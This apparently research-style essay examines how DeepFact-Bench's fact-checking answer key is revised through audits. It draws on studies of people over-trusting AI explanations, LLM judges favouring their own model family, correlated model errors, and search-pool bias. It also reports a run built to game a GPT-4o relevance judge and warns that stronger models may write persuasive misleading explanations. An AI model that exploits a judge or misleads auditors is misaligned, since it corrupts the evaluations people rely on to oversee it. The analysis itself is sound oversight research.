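Repeated challenges make the problem worse. In the first round, the students kept 19 of the 23 correct verdicts that SmolAgents wrongly disputed, or 83%. If three challengers in a row made the same mistake, and each ruling independently had the same chance of keeping the correct verdict, that verdict would survive all three with probability $(19/23)^3$, or about 56%. Once a wrong verdict replaces it, the error stays until a challenger that doesn't make the same mistake disputes it. Real auditors remember their earlier rulings, so the actual losses are probably smaller.

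### How often people accept a wrong rationale

When SmolAgents wrongly disputed the students' correct verdict on a hidden claim, the students abandoned that verdict 17% of the time. With only 23 such claims, the true rate could be from about 7% to 37%. When the agent was right and the students were wrong, they accepted the correction 80% of the time, so they were judging the challenges and not just deferring to them.

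The students in the study committed to a verdict before they saw the agent's, and they didn't know how good the agents were. This should stop auditors from deferring to an agent because of its reputation, but it does much less to stop them from being swayed by a rationale that is convincing in itself.

Controlled experiments on fact-checking show how strong that effect can be. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) recruited 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims, another also saw passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw an explanation by ChatGPT, which judged 78% of the claims correctly.

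| What people saw | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Overall, the explanations helped as much as the passages and took less than half the time to read. But where ChatGPT was wrong, people did worse than those who had no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the topic and trusted the explanation.

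When ChatGPT was wrong, its explanations cut people's accuracy from 49% to 35%, a net loss of 29% of the correct answers they would otherwise have given. DeepFact's students lost 17% of theirs. When ChatGPT was right, its explanations removed about two thirds of people's errors, compared with 80% for the students. The students did better on both counts, as one would expect of specialists whose pay depended on passing hidden tests. The comparison is rough because Si and colleagues compared separate groups of people, while DeepFact followed the same people before and after they saw the agent's case.

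Si and colleagues also tried showing people two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. This reduced over-reliance, but people were no more accurate than with the passages alone. An audit is similar, in that the auditor also reads a case for each verdict. But the same model wrote both of these explanations, so neither had an advantage in style. In DeepFact's first round, by contrast, auditors compared a student's brief justification with the output of an agent that had searched the web.

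Explanations tied closely to evidence seem safer. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), the explanations extracted the relevant parts of the evidence and described how each contributed to the AI's verdict or its certainty. People who read them relied on wrong advice no more than people who saw no explanation. This is encouraging for DeepFact, whose verifiers must also present evidence. However, the paper warns that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that discusses the same findings, adds that they come from one type of model and that more powerful models may write misleading explanations that are more persuasive.

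The evidence on citations is mixed. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while source citations and visible inconsistencies were associated with less over-reliance. But in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated AI answers over three rounds treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. Citations probably help people who open them but harm the judgment of people who only count them. Checking a single hard claim in DeepFact can take hours, so auditors will be tempted to count citations instead of reading them.

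### How suggestions change a whole set of labels

An auditor can also come to favour a verifier's way of reasoning without finding any single rationale especially persuasive. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled the themes in quotes from community conversations. Some worked alone, and others first saw labels suggested by a language model. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

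Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When it saw the suggestions, it chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how they were displayed. People who saw suggestions were no faster but reported more confidence in their answers. The shift also changed the apparent findings. One theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 quotes to 19.

The researchers then used F1 to score the models against the labels those models had influenced. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds.

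| Model | F1 against unassisted labels | F1 against labels made with that model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Both models scored far higher against labels they had helped to produce. Neither had changed at all.

DeepFact should be much less vulnerable. Its students were specialists checking facts, while the crowdworkers were interpreting themes on which people often disagree. Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might be less easily swayed. The students also wrote down their own verdicts first, whereas the crowdworkers saw the suggestions before answering. But some of DeepFact's verdicts also involve interpretation, such as whether a source supports a sentence "as stated", and on those claims the students were in a position closer to the crowdworkers'.

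To check whether the students' verdicts were stable, Huang and colleagues had them relabel the ordinary claims about a month after the last round. The students gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time, but they could see all the agents' verdicts and rationales as they relabelled. A rationale that misled a student the first time could easily do so again, so the result shows consistency but does not rule out a lasting influence from the agents.

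### When the auditor's standard moves

An auditor's criteria can also drift. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, nine practitioners graded a language model's attempts to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. Two of them required everything the model extracted to be a proper noun, and at first they failed any output that broke this rule. After seeing how often the outputs contained other words, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns, which fitted the rule to what the model usually did. One of the two also admitted to giving bad grades to outputs they didn't think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

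An auditor could relax DeepFact's standard in the same way. If challengers regularly call a sentence Supported when only its main point holds, the auditor may start treating errors in minor details as unimportant. Verifiers that overlook those errors would then score higher.

An expert's judgement can also change without a change of standard. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate AI-generated research ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. Each researcher also rated one human-written idea in both waves, without knowing that it would reappear. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise may be due to chance. Individual ratings were much less steady, with a test-retest reliability of 0.59 (1 would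 mean perfect agreement). Researchers gave about the same weight to originality, clarity and the other criteria in both waves. Despite the paper's title, these results look more like noise than a shift in standards.

Between the waves, the team tuned an AI system to the first wave's ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second. The new ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared once the team allowed for the change in the repeated idea's rating. Similarly, if a later challenger in a benchmark wins more disputes than an earlier one did, the auditor may simply have become more lenient.

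### AI agents as auditors

Huang and colleagues plan to have agents audit most future updates, and to bring in experts periodically to recalibrate the benchmark. They tested agent auditing with the same three agents that had served as challengers. Each agent first checked the hidden claims alone. Each then audited the other two by choosing between its own verdicts and theirs, which gave six pairings.

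In all six audits, the audited verdicts were more accurate than the original verdicts of the agent under audit. This is weak evidence when a strong agent audits a weak one, because the strong agent could achieve it by always siding with itself. The two versions of DeepFact-Eval provide better evidence. Whichever version audited the other, the result was more accurate than either had been alone. An agent auditor can therefore combine what two verifiers get right, at least when they are this closely related.

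Weak and strong auditors also did about equally well. SmolAgents auditing DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5 reached roughly the same accuracy as DeepFact-Eval auditing SmolAgents. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does. That is plausible, but similar results are also to be expected because both audits start from the same two sets of verdicts. They therefore share the claims that both agents got wrong, which neither auditor can correct.

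The experiment also differs from the planned use in two ways. Each auditor was a party to the disputes it settled, whereas a benchmark's auditor would normally rule between a challenger and the existing key. All three agents also ran on OpenAI models. The results therefore can't show how a benchmark's auditor would treat a verifier built on another company's model.

### Errors that verifier and auditor share

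Studies of language models as judges suggest that this matters. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult questions. The judges had to decide from their own knowledge whether each answer was right. To measure how similar a judge was to the model it judged, the researchers also gave both a multiple-choice version of the questions and computed

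$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree, weighted by the probability each assigns to every option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and higher values mean more similar mistakes.

Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. This was partly because the more similar models were often also more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

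A judge without an answer key will mark a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, even if it has no taste for a similar model's style. Models often share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. Two models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more, because better models tended to make more similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues found the same trend. Choosing an auditor from another company should therefore help, but perhaps not much.

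A simple calculation shows what is at stake. If two agents are each wrong on a share $p$ of claims and their errors have correlation $r$, the share on which both are wrong is

$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

SmolAgents was wrong on about 27% of the hidden claims. For two agents with that error rate, a realistic correlation is 0.53 if they come from the same model family and 0.34 if they come from different families. These are the correlations between AI judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study that used panels of such judges to validate product data.

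| How the two agents are related | Error correlation | Both wrong, share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 7% |
| Different model families | 0.34 | 14% |
| Same model family | 0.53 | 18% |

None of these shared errors would reach the auditor. Choosing the second agent from a different model family removes about a third of the shared errors beyond those expected if the agents' errors were unrelated. The figures are only illustrative, because judging product data differs from checking research claims, and DeepFact's agents look up evidence instead of relying on memory. Looking up evidence should reduce shared errors, but by less if the agents search in similar ways.

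Access to evidence may also explain why DeepFact's experiment differed from these studies. In the work by Kim and colleagues, judges underrated models more accurate than themselves because they could not recognize correct answers they could not have given themselves. SmolAgents had no obvious difficulty of this kind with DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5. It could read the stronger agent's evidence, and an auditor can learn things from a written source that it would not have found alone.

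### Do models prefer their own kind of writing?

When a claim does reach the auditor, an agent in that role might also be biased towards rationales that resemble its own. The evidence for this is mixed, partly because a judge that rates its own answer highly may simply have given a good answer.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing how different judges rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written an answer did almost nothing to prevent this, and revealing the names reduced the bias by only about 8%. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found a modest effect in newer models. Across 7,489 decisions, its judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) were less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family, after the researchers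 adjusted for each judge's strictness and how often each model's responses were unacceptable.

The link between judge and model can also be indirect. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favour models trained on data they generated, and that this bias is hard to detect, especially on subjective questions. A maintainer who compares only the names of the underlying models could miss this link.

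By contrast, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds no detectable preference among models for their own text. It also cites a study of 20 judges comparing answers of equal quality, in which eight judges favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. But models do seem to share a preference for model-written text in general. This could matter just as much for an audit, because the first rationales in DeepFact-Bench came from people. An agent auditor with this preference would therefore lean toward the challenger, whichever company's model it ran on.

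Telling the agent to consider only the evidence may not be enough. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the grading criterion for medical conversations while leaving the responses unchanged, so a judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict each time. Gemma did so in only 16.8% of cases and LLaMA in 32.2%. A current frontier model would probably follow instructions more closely, but a maintainer could run the same test on any agent auditor before relying on it.

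Adding more agent auditors helps less than their number suggests. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation $\bar r$, together they supply about as much independent evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar r}$$

unrelated judges. By this measure, the 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* were worth about 2.6, although the panel still did better than any single member. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) put the value of its nine judges at 2.18. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), even 32 judges supplied only about two votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) obtained a somewhat higher figure, 3.5 for ten judges, and points out that it applies even when all ten agree. A unanimous panel of agent auditors is therefore much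 weaker evidence than a unanimous panel of people with unrelated blind spots.

### How the balance changes as the key improves

So far the benefits of auditing have clearly outweighed the harm. In DeepFact's first round, only one in nine of the revisions the students accepted on hidden claims was wrong. But that proportion depends on how many errors are left to correct and how many of them the challenger also makes.

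After three rounds, the key is wrong on 13 of the 143 hidden claims. Suppose a fourth challenger is right on 87% of them, and the auditors go on accepting 80% of correct challenges and 17% of wrong ones. If the challenger's errors are unrelated to the key's, the expected result is about nine good revisions and three bad ones. If the challenger shares 71% of the key's errors, as SmolAgents did after the first round, the expected result is about three good revisions and one or two bad ones. The key would improve in both cases, but bad revisions would make up about a quarter of the total in the first case and a third in the second.

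## How search habits enter the answer key

Verifiers that reason differently can still make the same error. If none of them finds the document that settles a claim, they may all return the same wrong verdict, and the auditor may agree with them. DeepFact-Bench is vulnerable to this because its verdicts depend on what someone has found. A Supported verdict requires a source, and the labelling guidelines from Huang and colleagues include missing evidence among the grounds for Inconclusive. In practice, a claim gets the same label whether no supporting source exists or the search failed to find one.

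One report in the benchmark called reinforcement learning the most promising approach to scheduling in dynamic, uncertain environments. The expert went through recent survey articles, found none that established this, and marked the sentence Inconclusive. The verdict is reasonable, but a survey the expert missed could overturn it.

Another report stated that the PILLAR trial had found in 2024 that 75% of US participants preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The expert marked this claim Contradictory because the cited press release did not mention the trial, and because a trial registry gave the trial's expected completion date as December 2025, too late for final results in 2024. The missing mention shows that the citation is wrong. The registry date is weaker evidence because trials can publish interim results, and only a further search could show whether this one did.

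Search also affects how verifiers score. Older fact-checking systems compare claims with short snippets from search results, and Huang and colleagues observe that these systems often default to "unsupported" when the search fails. One such system, SAFE, recognised only 40.6% of the claims that the answer key marks as Supported. GPT-Researcher recognised 98.9%, but a third of its Supported verdicts were wrong according to the key, because it accepted sources that were merely on the right topic.

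### What DeepFact-Eval can find

DeepFact-Eval searches the web through Google. For each claim, it takes at most two steps and sends up to five queries in each, for a maximum of ten. It keeps at most 40 sources. In the GPT-4.1 version, a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, summarizes the documents. These limits keep down the cost, which is still about half a million input tokens and $1.16 per claim.

For most claims this is probably enough. But a decisive source may be missing from Google's index or appear too far down the results. It may be in another language, or use an older name that matches none of the ten queries. Even if the agent retrieves the right document, the summary may leave out the crucial table, and the follow-up questions may not cover it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFact-Eval sometimes misses critical evidence because its retrieval is incomplete.

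An auditor who only compares the two rationales won't fill such a gap, and Huang and colleagues look to stronger verifiers to bring in more evidence. But a stronger model may not be enough. If it sends similar queries to the same search engine, it will read the documents more carefully, but they will mostly be the same ones.

Even experts who judge independently of a verifier may search the same way it does. The team also tested DeepFact-Eval on ExpertQA, a benchmark of experts' questions with answers written by language models. Experts relabelled 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict, and sided with DeepFact-Eval on 28. They could use search engines and language-model tools. Because the verdicts were hidden, the experts couldn't defer to them, but they could still have found the same pages as DeepFact-Eval and missed the same ones.

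### How a failed search becomes a settled verdict

Suppose a report on river pollution says that a 2009 upgrade halved the nitrogen released by the treatment plant in Vale Novo, an invented Portuguese town. The claim is true, but the only document with measurements from before and after the upgrade is a scanned report in Portuguese by the regional water authority, filed under the plant's former name.

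1. A student remembers that the upgrade was a success and marks the sentence Supported, with one line of justification and no source.
2. DeepFact-Eval sends its ten queries. It finds news stories about the cost of the upgrade, a contractor's brochure and some general papers on nitrogen removal, but no measurements. It returns Inconclusive, with a rationale that lists everything it checked.
3. The auditor compares a recollection with a documented search and accepts the challenge. Given the definitions and the evidence at hand, this is a sensible ruling, but it replaces a correct verdict with a wrong one.
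4. The next challenger runs on a better model but uses the same search engine. It finds the same documents and also returns Inconclusive. Because it agrees with the key, there is no dispute to audit.
5. Another verifier, which also searches regional archives in several languages, finds the water authority's report and returns Supported. The benchmark marks it wrong.

This last verifier would probably win an audit, because measurements are better evidence than a list of failed searches. But it may never get one, because Huang and colleagues plan to control costs by holding an audit only when a verifier outperforms the current benchmark on the hidden test claims. Searching more widely probably does little to improve a verifier's score on those claims, since most contain a planted error and the rest cite their source.

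Each claim in the test split accounts for about 0.16 percentage points of a verifier's score. If ten claims were like the one about Vale Novo, the archive-searching verifier would score 1.6 points lower than an otherwise equal verifier that relied on Google, when it should score 1.6 points higher. Nobody knows how many such claims the benchmark contains.

### Pooling in the evaluation of search engines

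Researchers who evaluate search engines have long had a similar problem. To score an engine, they need to know which documents are relevant to each test query, but a collection can contain half a million documents or more, too many for people to read. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation workshop run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, therefore adopted a method called pooling. For each query, the organisers merge the top results from every participating system, often the first 100, into a pool. Human assessors judge only the pool, and the scoring treats all other documents as irrelevant.

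This can underrate a system tested later. Suppose it returns ten documents, six of them relevant, and that earlier systems had found only three of those six. The benchmark counts only those three as relevant, so the system's measured precision is 30% instead of 60%. Like the archive-searching verifier, it loses points for finding something earlier systems missed.

*How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (Zobel, 1998) estimated the size of this effect with a leave-one-system-out test, which takes a system that contributed to the pool, deletes the relevant documents that only this system found, and scores it again. The change in score estimates how much a similar system would have lost if it had arrived after the pool was closed. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick et al., 2007) compiled results for several TREC collections.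 Except for Zobel's own figures, these results come from a stricter version of the test that deletes all documents found only by systems from the same research group.

| Collection | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| TREC-5 (Zobel's version) | 0.5% |
| TREC-8, mostly news | 0.8% |
| TREC-9, web pages | 1.1% |
| TREC-3 (Zobel's version) | 2.2% |
| AQUAINT, news, 2005 | 3.2% |
| Terabyte, web pages, 2005 | 3.9% |
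| TREC-8, cross-language | 6.3% |
| TREC 2001, cross-language | 8.0% |
| Terabyte, web pages, 2004 | 9.6% |

Changes of one or two percent are no larger than those caused by using different assessors, so researchers considered the early collections fair to new systems.

But the average can hide a large effect on one unusual system. On AQUAINT, a system from the company Sabir Research lost 23% of its score when Buckley and colleagues removed its unique finds. It was only slightly better than the median system. Most of the others relied heavily on the words in the query's title, while Sabir's built its queries from 250 terms that were common in relevant documents from an earlier collection. It contributed 2,750 documents to the pool, including 405 relevant ones that none of the other 49 runs (a run is one system's set of results) had contributed.

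The other runs were quite varied, and many involved human searchers. But the collection was large, and documents containing the title words filled most of the places in the pool. Relevant documents that used other words ranked too low to be judged.

The test also cannot detect a bias that all the participating systems share. In the Terabyte collections, most runs searched with the title words, so other participants had usually found the same kinds of documents as the system being left out. Buckley and colleagues suspected a strong bias towards title words there, but had only circumstantial evidence. An equivalent test for DeepFact-Bench would undo the revisions that only one challenger had won and re-score that challenger. Because the challengers were so similar, the test would miss much of any bias they shared.

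### Why well-built pools often stay reliable

Pooling can nevertheless work well for decades. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) ran three neural search systems and two keyword-based ones on the TREC-8 collection from 1999. They pooled the results with those of 52 original runs that had not contributed to the first pool. Assessors judged the 3,842 previously unjudged documents and found only 158 relevant, about 4%.

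The researchers then ranked 134 runs with the old judgments and again with the expanded ones. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which, if there are no ties, is

$$\tau = 1 - 2q$$

where $q$ is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1. For average precision, a score that rewards placing relevant documents near the top, $\tau$ was 0.993. That means only about 30 of the 8,911 pairs changed order.

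Voorhees and colleagues attribute their result to the way TREC-8 was built. For 50 queries, assessors had judged 86,830 documents drawn from the top 100 results of 71 varied runs. In some of those runs, people searched by hand and found many documents that the automatic systems had missed. By contrast, *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) simulated pools built from only one type of system to see whether they were biased against another type. Voorhees and colleagues note that because it studied shallow pools, it does not contradict their result.

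The evidence from Voorhees and colleagues has limits, some of which they point out. Two of the three neural systems did worse than plain keyword search, partly because the team had not adapted them to the collection. Better systems might have found more unjudged relevant documents, although the team thinks it unlikely that any would find enough to matter.

A high correlation across 134 runs can also hide unfairness to a few of them. In another experiment, the team deleted the 1,131 relevant documents that only the human-assisted runs had contributed, then added new pools from the neural systems and other automatic runs. The new pools recovered fewer than 100 of the deleted documents. The ranking barely changed ($\tau$ = 0.98), even though about a fifth of the known relevant documents were gone. Most automatic systems had never found those documents, so they lost nothing, and the human-assisted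 runs were good enough to stay ahead without them. A stable ranking of familiar systems is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark will be fair to a new kind of system.

DeepFact-Bench, with only two designs of challenger so far, has had far less variety than TREC-8.

### When language models judge relevance

In pooling, the tested systems influence which documents get judged, but people do the judging. Language models can now do that too. UMBRELA, for example, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade how relevant a document is to a query. Its developers compared its judgments with human ones at TREC 2024 and found that the two ranked systems similarly, with a $\tau$ of 0.89. They concluded that UMBRELA's judgments could replace fully manual ones for measuring how well systems perform.

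Clarke and Dietz (2024) disputed this conclusion in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. Agreement was much weaker among the 20 best systems, where $\tau$ was 0.51. Clarke's team had also entered a run designed to exploit automatic judging. The team collected documents from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and ranked them by those grades. This run placed fifth under UMBRELA's judgments and 28th under the human judgments.

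Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA to reorder its results. The systems improved according to the human judgments, so developers have a good reason to do this. But UMBRELA's judgments became much less reliable for identifying the best system.

| Systems compared | $\tau$ with human judgments, original systems | $\tau$ after reordering with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
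| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

UMBRELA's judgments and human judgments produced different orders for seven of the ten pairs among the top five systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's judgments, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 with human ones.

The inflated scores are the clearest evidence of circularity. The change in ranking is harder to interpret, because reordering also made the systems more alike. People had also judged only 27 queries, too few to reliably separate systems with similar scores. The simulation is an extreme case, since it used the same judgments to reorder the documents and to score them.

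*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keywords. If researchers defined the relevant documents as BM25's top ten, BM25 would get a perfect score, and nobody would take the result seriously. The same flaw is less obvious when a language model is both ranker and judge, because its judgments usually look sensible. The paper adds that the flaw can arise by accident when a system's training data or methods overlap with the judge's.

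Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) found in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* that a judge can agree well with people and still favour its own system. They used each of eight re-rankers, which are models that reorder search results, to judge all eight. In 40% to 50% of comparisons, these judges matched human assessments or rankings at least as well as UMBRELA did. Yet they tended to rate their own re-ranker highest, followed by others from the same family. Judges that don't write out their reasoning also rated other re-rankers that don't above a family that does.

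Whether model-made judgments are good enough also depends on how researchers use them. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of a specialised Brazilian Portuguese collection, found that language models called too many documents relevant. Their judgments were still usable for comparing systems on measures that give more weight to relevant documents near the top, but inadequate for measures that only count the relevant documents in the top ten. DeepFact-Bench's accuracy score also counts every claim equally, so it has no such weighting to reduce the effect of wrong verdicts.

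DeepFact-Bench would come closer to this kind of circularity if an agent auditor searched the web the same way as the challenger. The auditor might fail to find the Vale Novo measurements for the same reasons and treat that failure as confirmation.

### Where the comparison with pooling breaks down

Audit-then-score is better than pooling in one respect, because a verifier that gets an audit can present a new source it has found. Under pooling, a search system that finds an unjudged document has no way to show that the document is relevant, and it loses credit until someone pays for new assessments.

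In other respects, pooling is safer. TREC assessors don't know which system returned a document, and no system argues for its results, whereas DeepFact's auditors read the challenger's case. Gaps in a pool are also easy to see, because researchers can count how many of a system's results nobody has judged. Some measures also allow for missing judgments. In DeepFact-Bench, every claim has a verdict, and the label Inconclusive covers both failed searches and conflicting sources, so a reader would have to study the rationale to tell which applies.

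The most important difference is that a challenge can replace an existing verdict, while pooling mostly leaves documents unjudged. Buckley and colleagues describe pooling's errors as conservative because they can only lower the scores of systems affected by the bias. If a new method beats older ones on a biased collection, its advantage is real and may be understated. The same is not true of DeepFact-Bench. When the Vale Novo verdict changed from Supported to Inconclusive, verifiers that had found the water authority's report lost the point, and those that had searched but not found it gained one. A new verifier can therefore take the lead because it misses the same sources as earlier challengers.

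## Evidence from benchmarks that have been revised

Shared mistakes and sympathetic auditors can move a score by a few points, but readers can't see them in a table of results. When a system's score rises after a revision, the old key may have wrongly penalized it, or the new key may have shifted toward the answers it tends to give. To judge which, a reader needs to know who proposed the changes, which systems gained, and whether anyone checked the new answers by a method that the tested systems had not influenced.

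### The DeepFact-Bench leaderboard

DeepFact-Eval scores far higher than the other systems on DeepFact-Bench, and two versions of it helped shape the benchmark's answer key. Huang and colleagues scored every system on the same final version of the test split.

| System | Model it runs on | Accuracy | Challenged the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | no |
| Factcheck-GPT | GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | no |
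| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | no |
| FIRE | GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | no |
| SmolAgents | GPT-4.1 | 68.8% | round 1 |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | no |
| DeepFact-Eval | Qwen-3-32B | 72.5% | no |
| DeepFact-Eval | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.5% | no |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | round 2 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | round 3 |

Roughly 60% of the verdicts in the key are Supported, so a system could score about 60% by accepting every sentence. None of the four older fact-checkers at the top of the table does better than that. They were built for short factual statements and would probably do badly against any reasonable key for research reports.

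The comparison between SmolAgents and GPT-Researcher is more informative. SmolAgents won many disputes in the first round and GPT-Researcher never challenged anything, yet the two finished level. If taking part gave a system a large and lasting advantage, SmolAgents should have finished ahead, unless later rounds reversed its wrong revisions or it was the weaker system to begin with. Scoring each system against all four versions of the key would show which systems gained from each round, but Huang and colleagues report only the scores on the final version.

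Part of DeepFact-Eval's lead over GPT-Researcher comes from spending more. It costs $1.16 per claim on GPT-4.1, against $0.18 for GPT-Researcher. A cheaper variant that checks ten related claims together costs $0.21 and scores 76.3%, so at similar cost the lead shrinks from 14.3 points to 7.2. But a larger search budget slightly lowered GPT-Researcher's score, so spending more is not enough to close the gap.

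Huang and colleagues resampled whole reports and estimated the lead over GPT-Researcher at 7.4 to 23.3 points (95% confidence interval). The interval accounts for chance in which reports they used, but not for wrong verdicts in the key, because the resamples reuse the same verdicts.

Such verdicts could explain the whole lead only under extreme assumptions. After the third round, the key was still wrong on 9% of the hidden test claims. Correcting a mistaken verdict would narrow the gap by two claims if GPT-Researcher was right and DeepFact-Eval was wrong. If the 9% rate held throughout the test split, this would have to be true of nearly four in five mistaken verdicts to erase the 14.3-point lead. That could happen if the key's mistakes were mostly rejections of true sentences, because GPT-Researcher marks roughly nine in ten sentences Supported and would get those right by default. On the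 hidden claims, however, no rival did better than DeepFact-Eval.

### Tests against keys that DeepFact-Eval did not shape

The best evidence that DeepFact-Eval is a capable verifier comes from benchmarks that were built without it. It scored 84.6% on SciFact and 82.0% on Factcheck-Bench against their original labels, close to its 83.4% on DeepFact-Bench. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, but if most of its DeepFact-Bench score came from labels that favored it, it would probably have scored much lower on the other two.

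DeepFact-Eval did much worse on ExpertQA. Huang and colleagues sampled 100 sentences that annotators had called definitely correct and 100 they had called definitely incorrect. DeepFact-Eval matched the label on only 110 of the 200, when guessing would have matched about 100. The team attributes this to the labels. Of the 90 disputed sentences, 14 made no factual claim (one advised the reader to narrow down a question). Experts relabelled 30 of the other 76 blind and sided with DeepFact-Eval on 28. If they had agreed with it at the same rate on all 76, more than a third of the "definite" labels in the sample would be wrong, but that estimate rests on only 30 sentences.

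The corrected accuracy figures for the other two benchmarks are less certain than the original ones, partly because reviewers looked only at disagreements. The 94.7% figure for SciFact also relies on an extrapolation. The abstracts did not justify 12 of the disputed labels. For another 17, experts compared blinded evidence. They could not settle seven, and in the other ten they preferred DeepFact-Eval's case four times and SciFact's six times. Huang and colleagues applied the rate of four in ten to all 17, which adds about seven cases to the 12.

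When experts chose between two sets of evidence without knowing the source, they chose the old benchmark's set more often. If only the 12 unjustified labels and the four blind wins count in DeepFact-Eval's favour, its accuracy is 93.1%. The 12 labels are weaker evidence than the four wins, because a label can be true even if an abstract doesn't justify it. If only the four wins count, DeepFact-Eval's accuracy is 86.7%.

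Members of the team did the blind relabelling for Factcheck-Bench themselves. The paper's appendix attributes 32 of the 36 disagreements to faulty or ambiguous labels, whereas the headline figure is based on 22. Using 32 would raise the corrected accuracy from 93.0% to 98%. The team acknowledges that many of these cases have no conclusive answer because the reasons for the original labels weren't recorded.

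The outside tests also leave out the claims for which a verifier's way of searching matters most. Huang and colleagues dropped SciFact's "no information" cases and Factcheck-Bench's "not supported" ones, and kept only the most confident labels from ExpertQA. A verifier that assumes no evidence exists when its search fails to find any would lose few points on the remaining claims. Since they report results on these sets only for DeepFact-Eval, the tests support its accuracy but not the size of its lead over other verifiers.

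### Companies that revise a test their own system takes

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the questions, kept 668 as they were, revised 1,143, and labelled 689 uncertain. They work at Alibaba, and the models they tested included Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

AI models helped at several points. In the first stage, they made eight attempts at each question, and if strong models consistently failed, that could prompt experts to review it again. In the second, two teams of human experts independently proposed repairs, and models could also propose some. The team's instructions also called for a model to choose among candidate answers or reject them all. Human experts made the final decisions and did not treat agreement among models as proof.

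The next table covers text-only questions. Its first three columns of figures are for those where the team changed the question or the answer, and the last is for the whole revised exam.

| Model | Before revision | After revision | Gain in points | Whole revised exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 29.9 | 48.2% |
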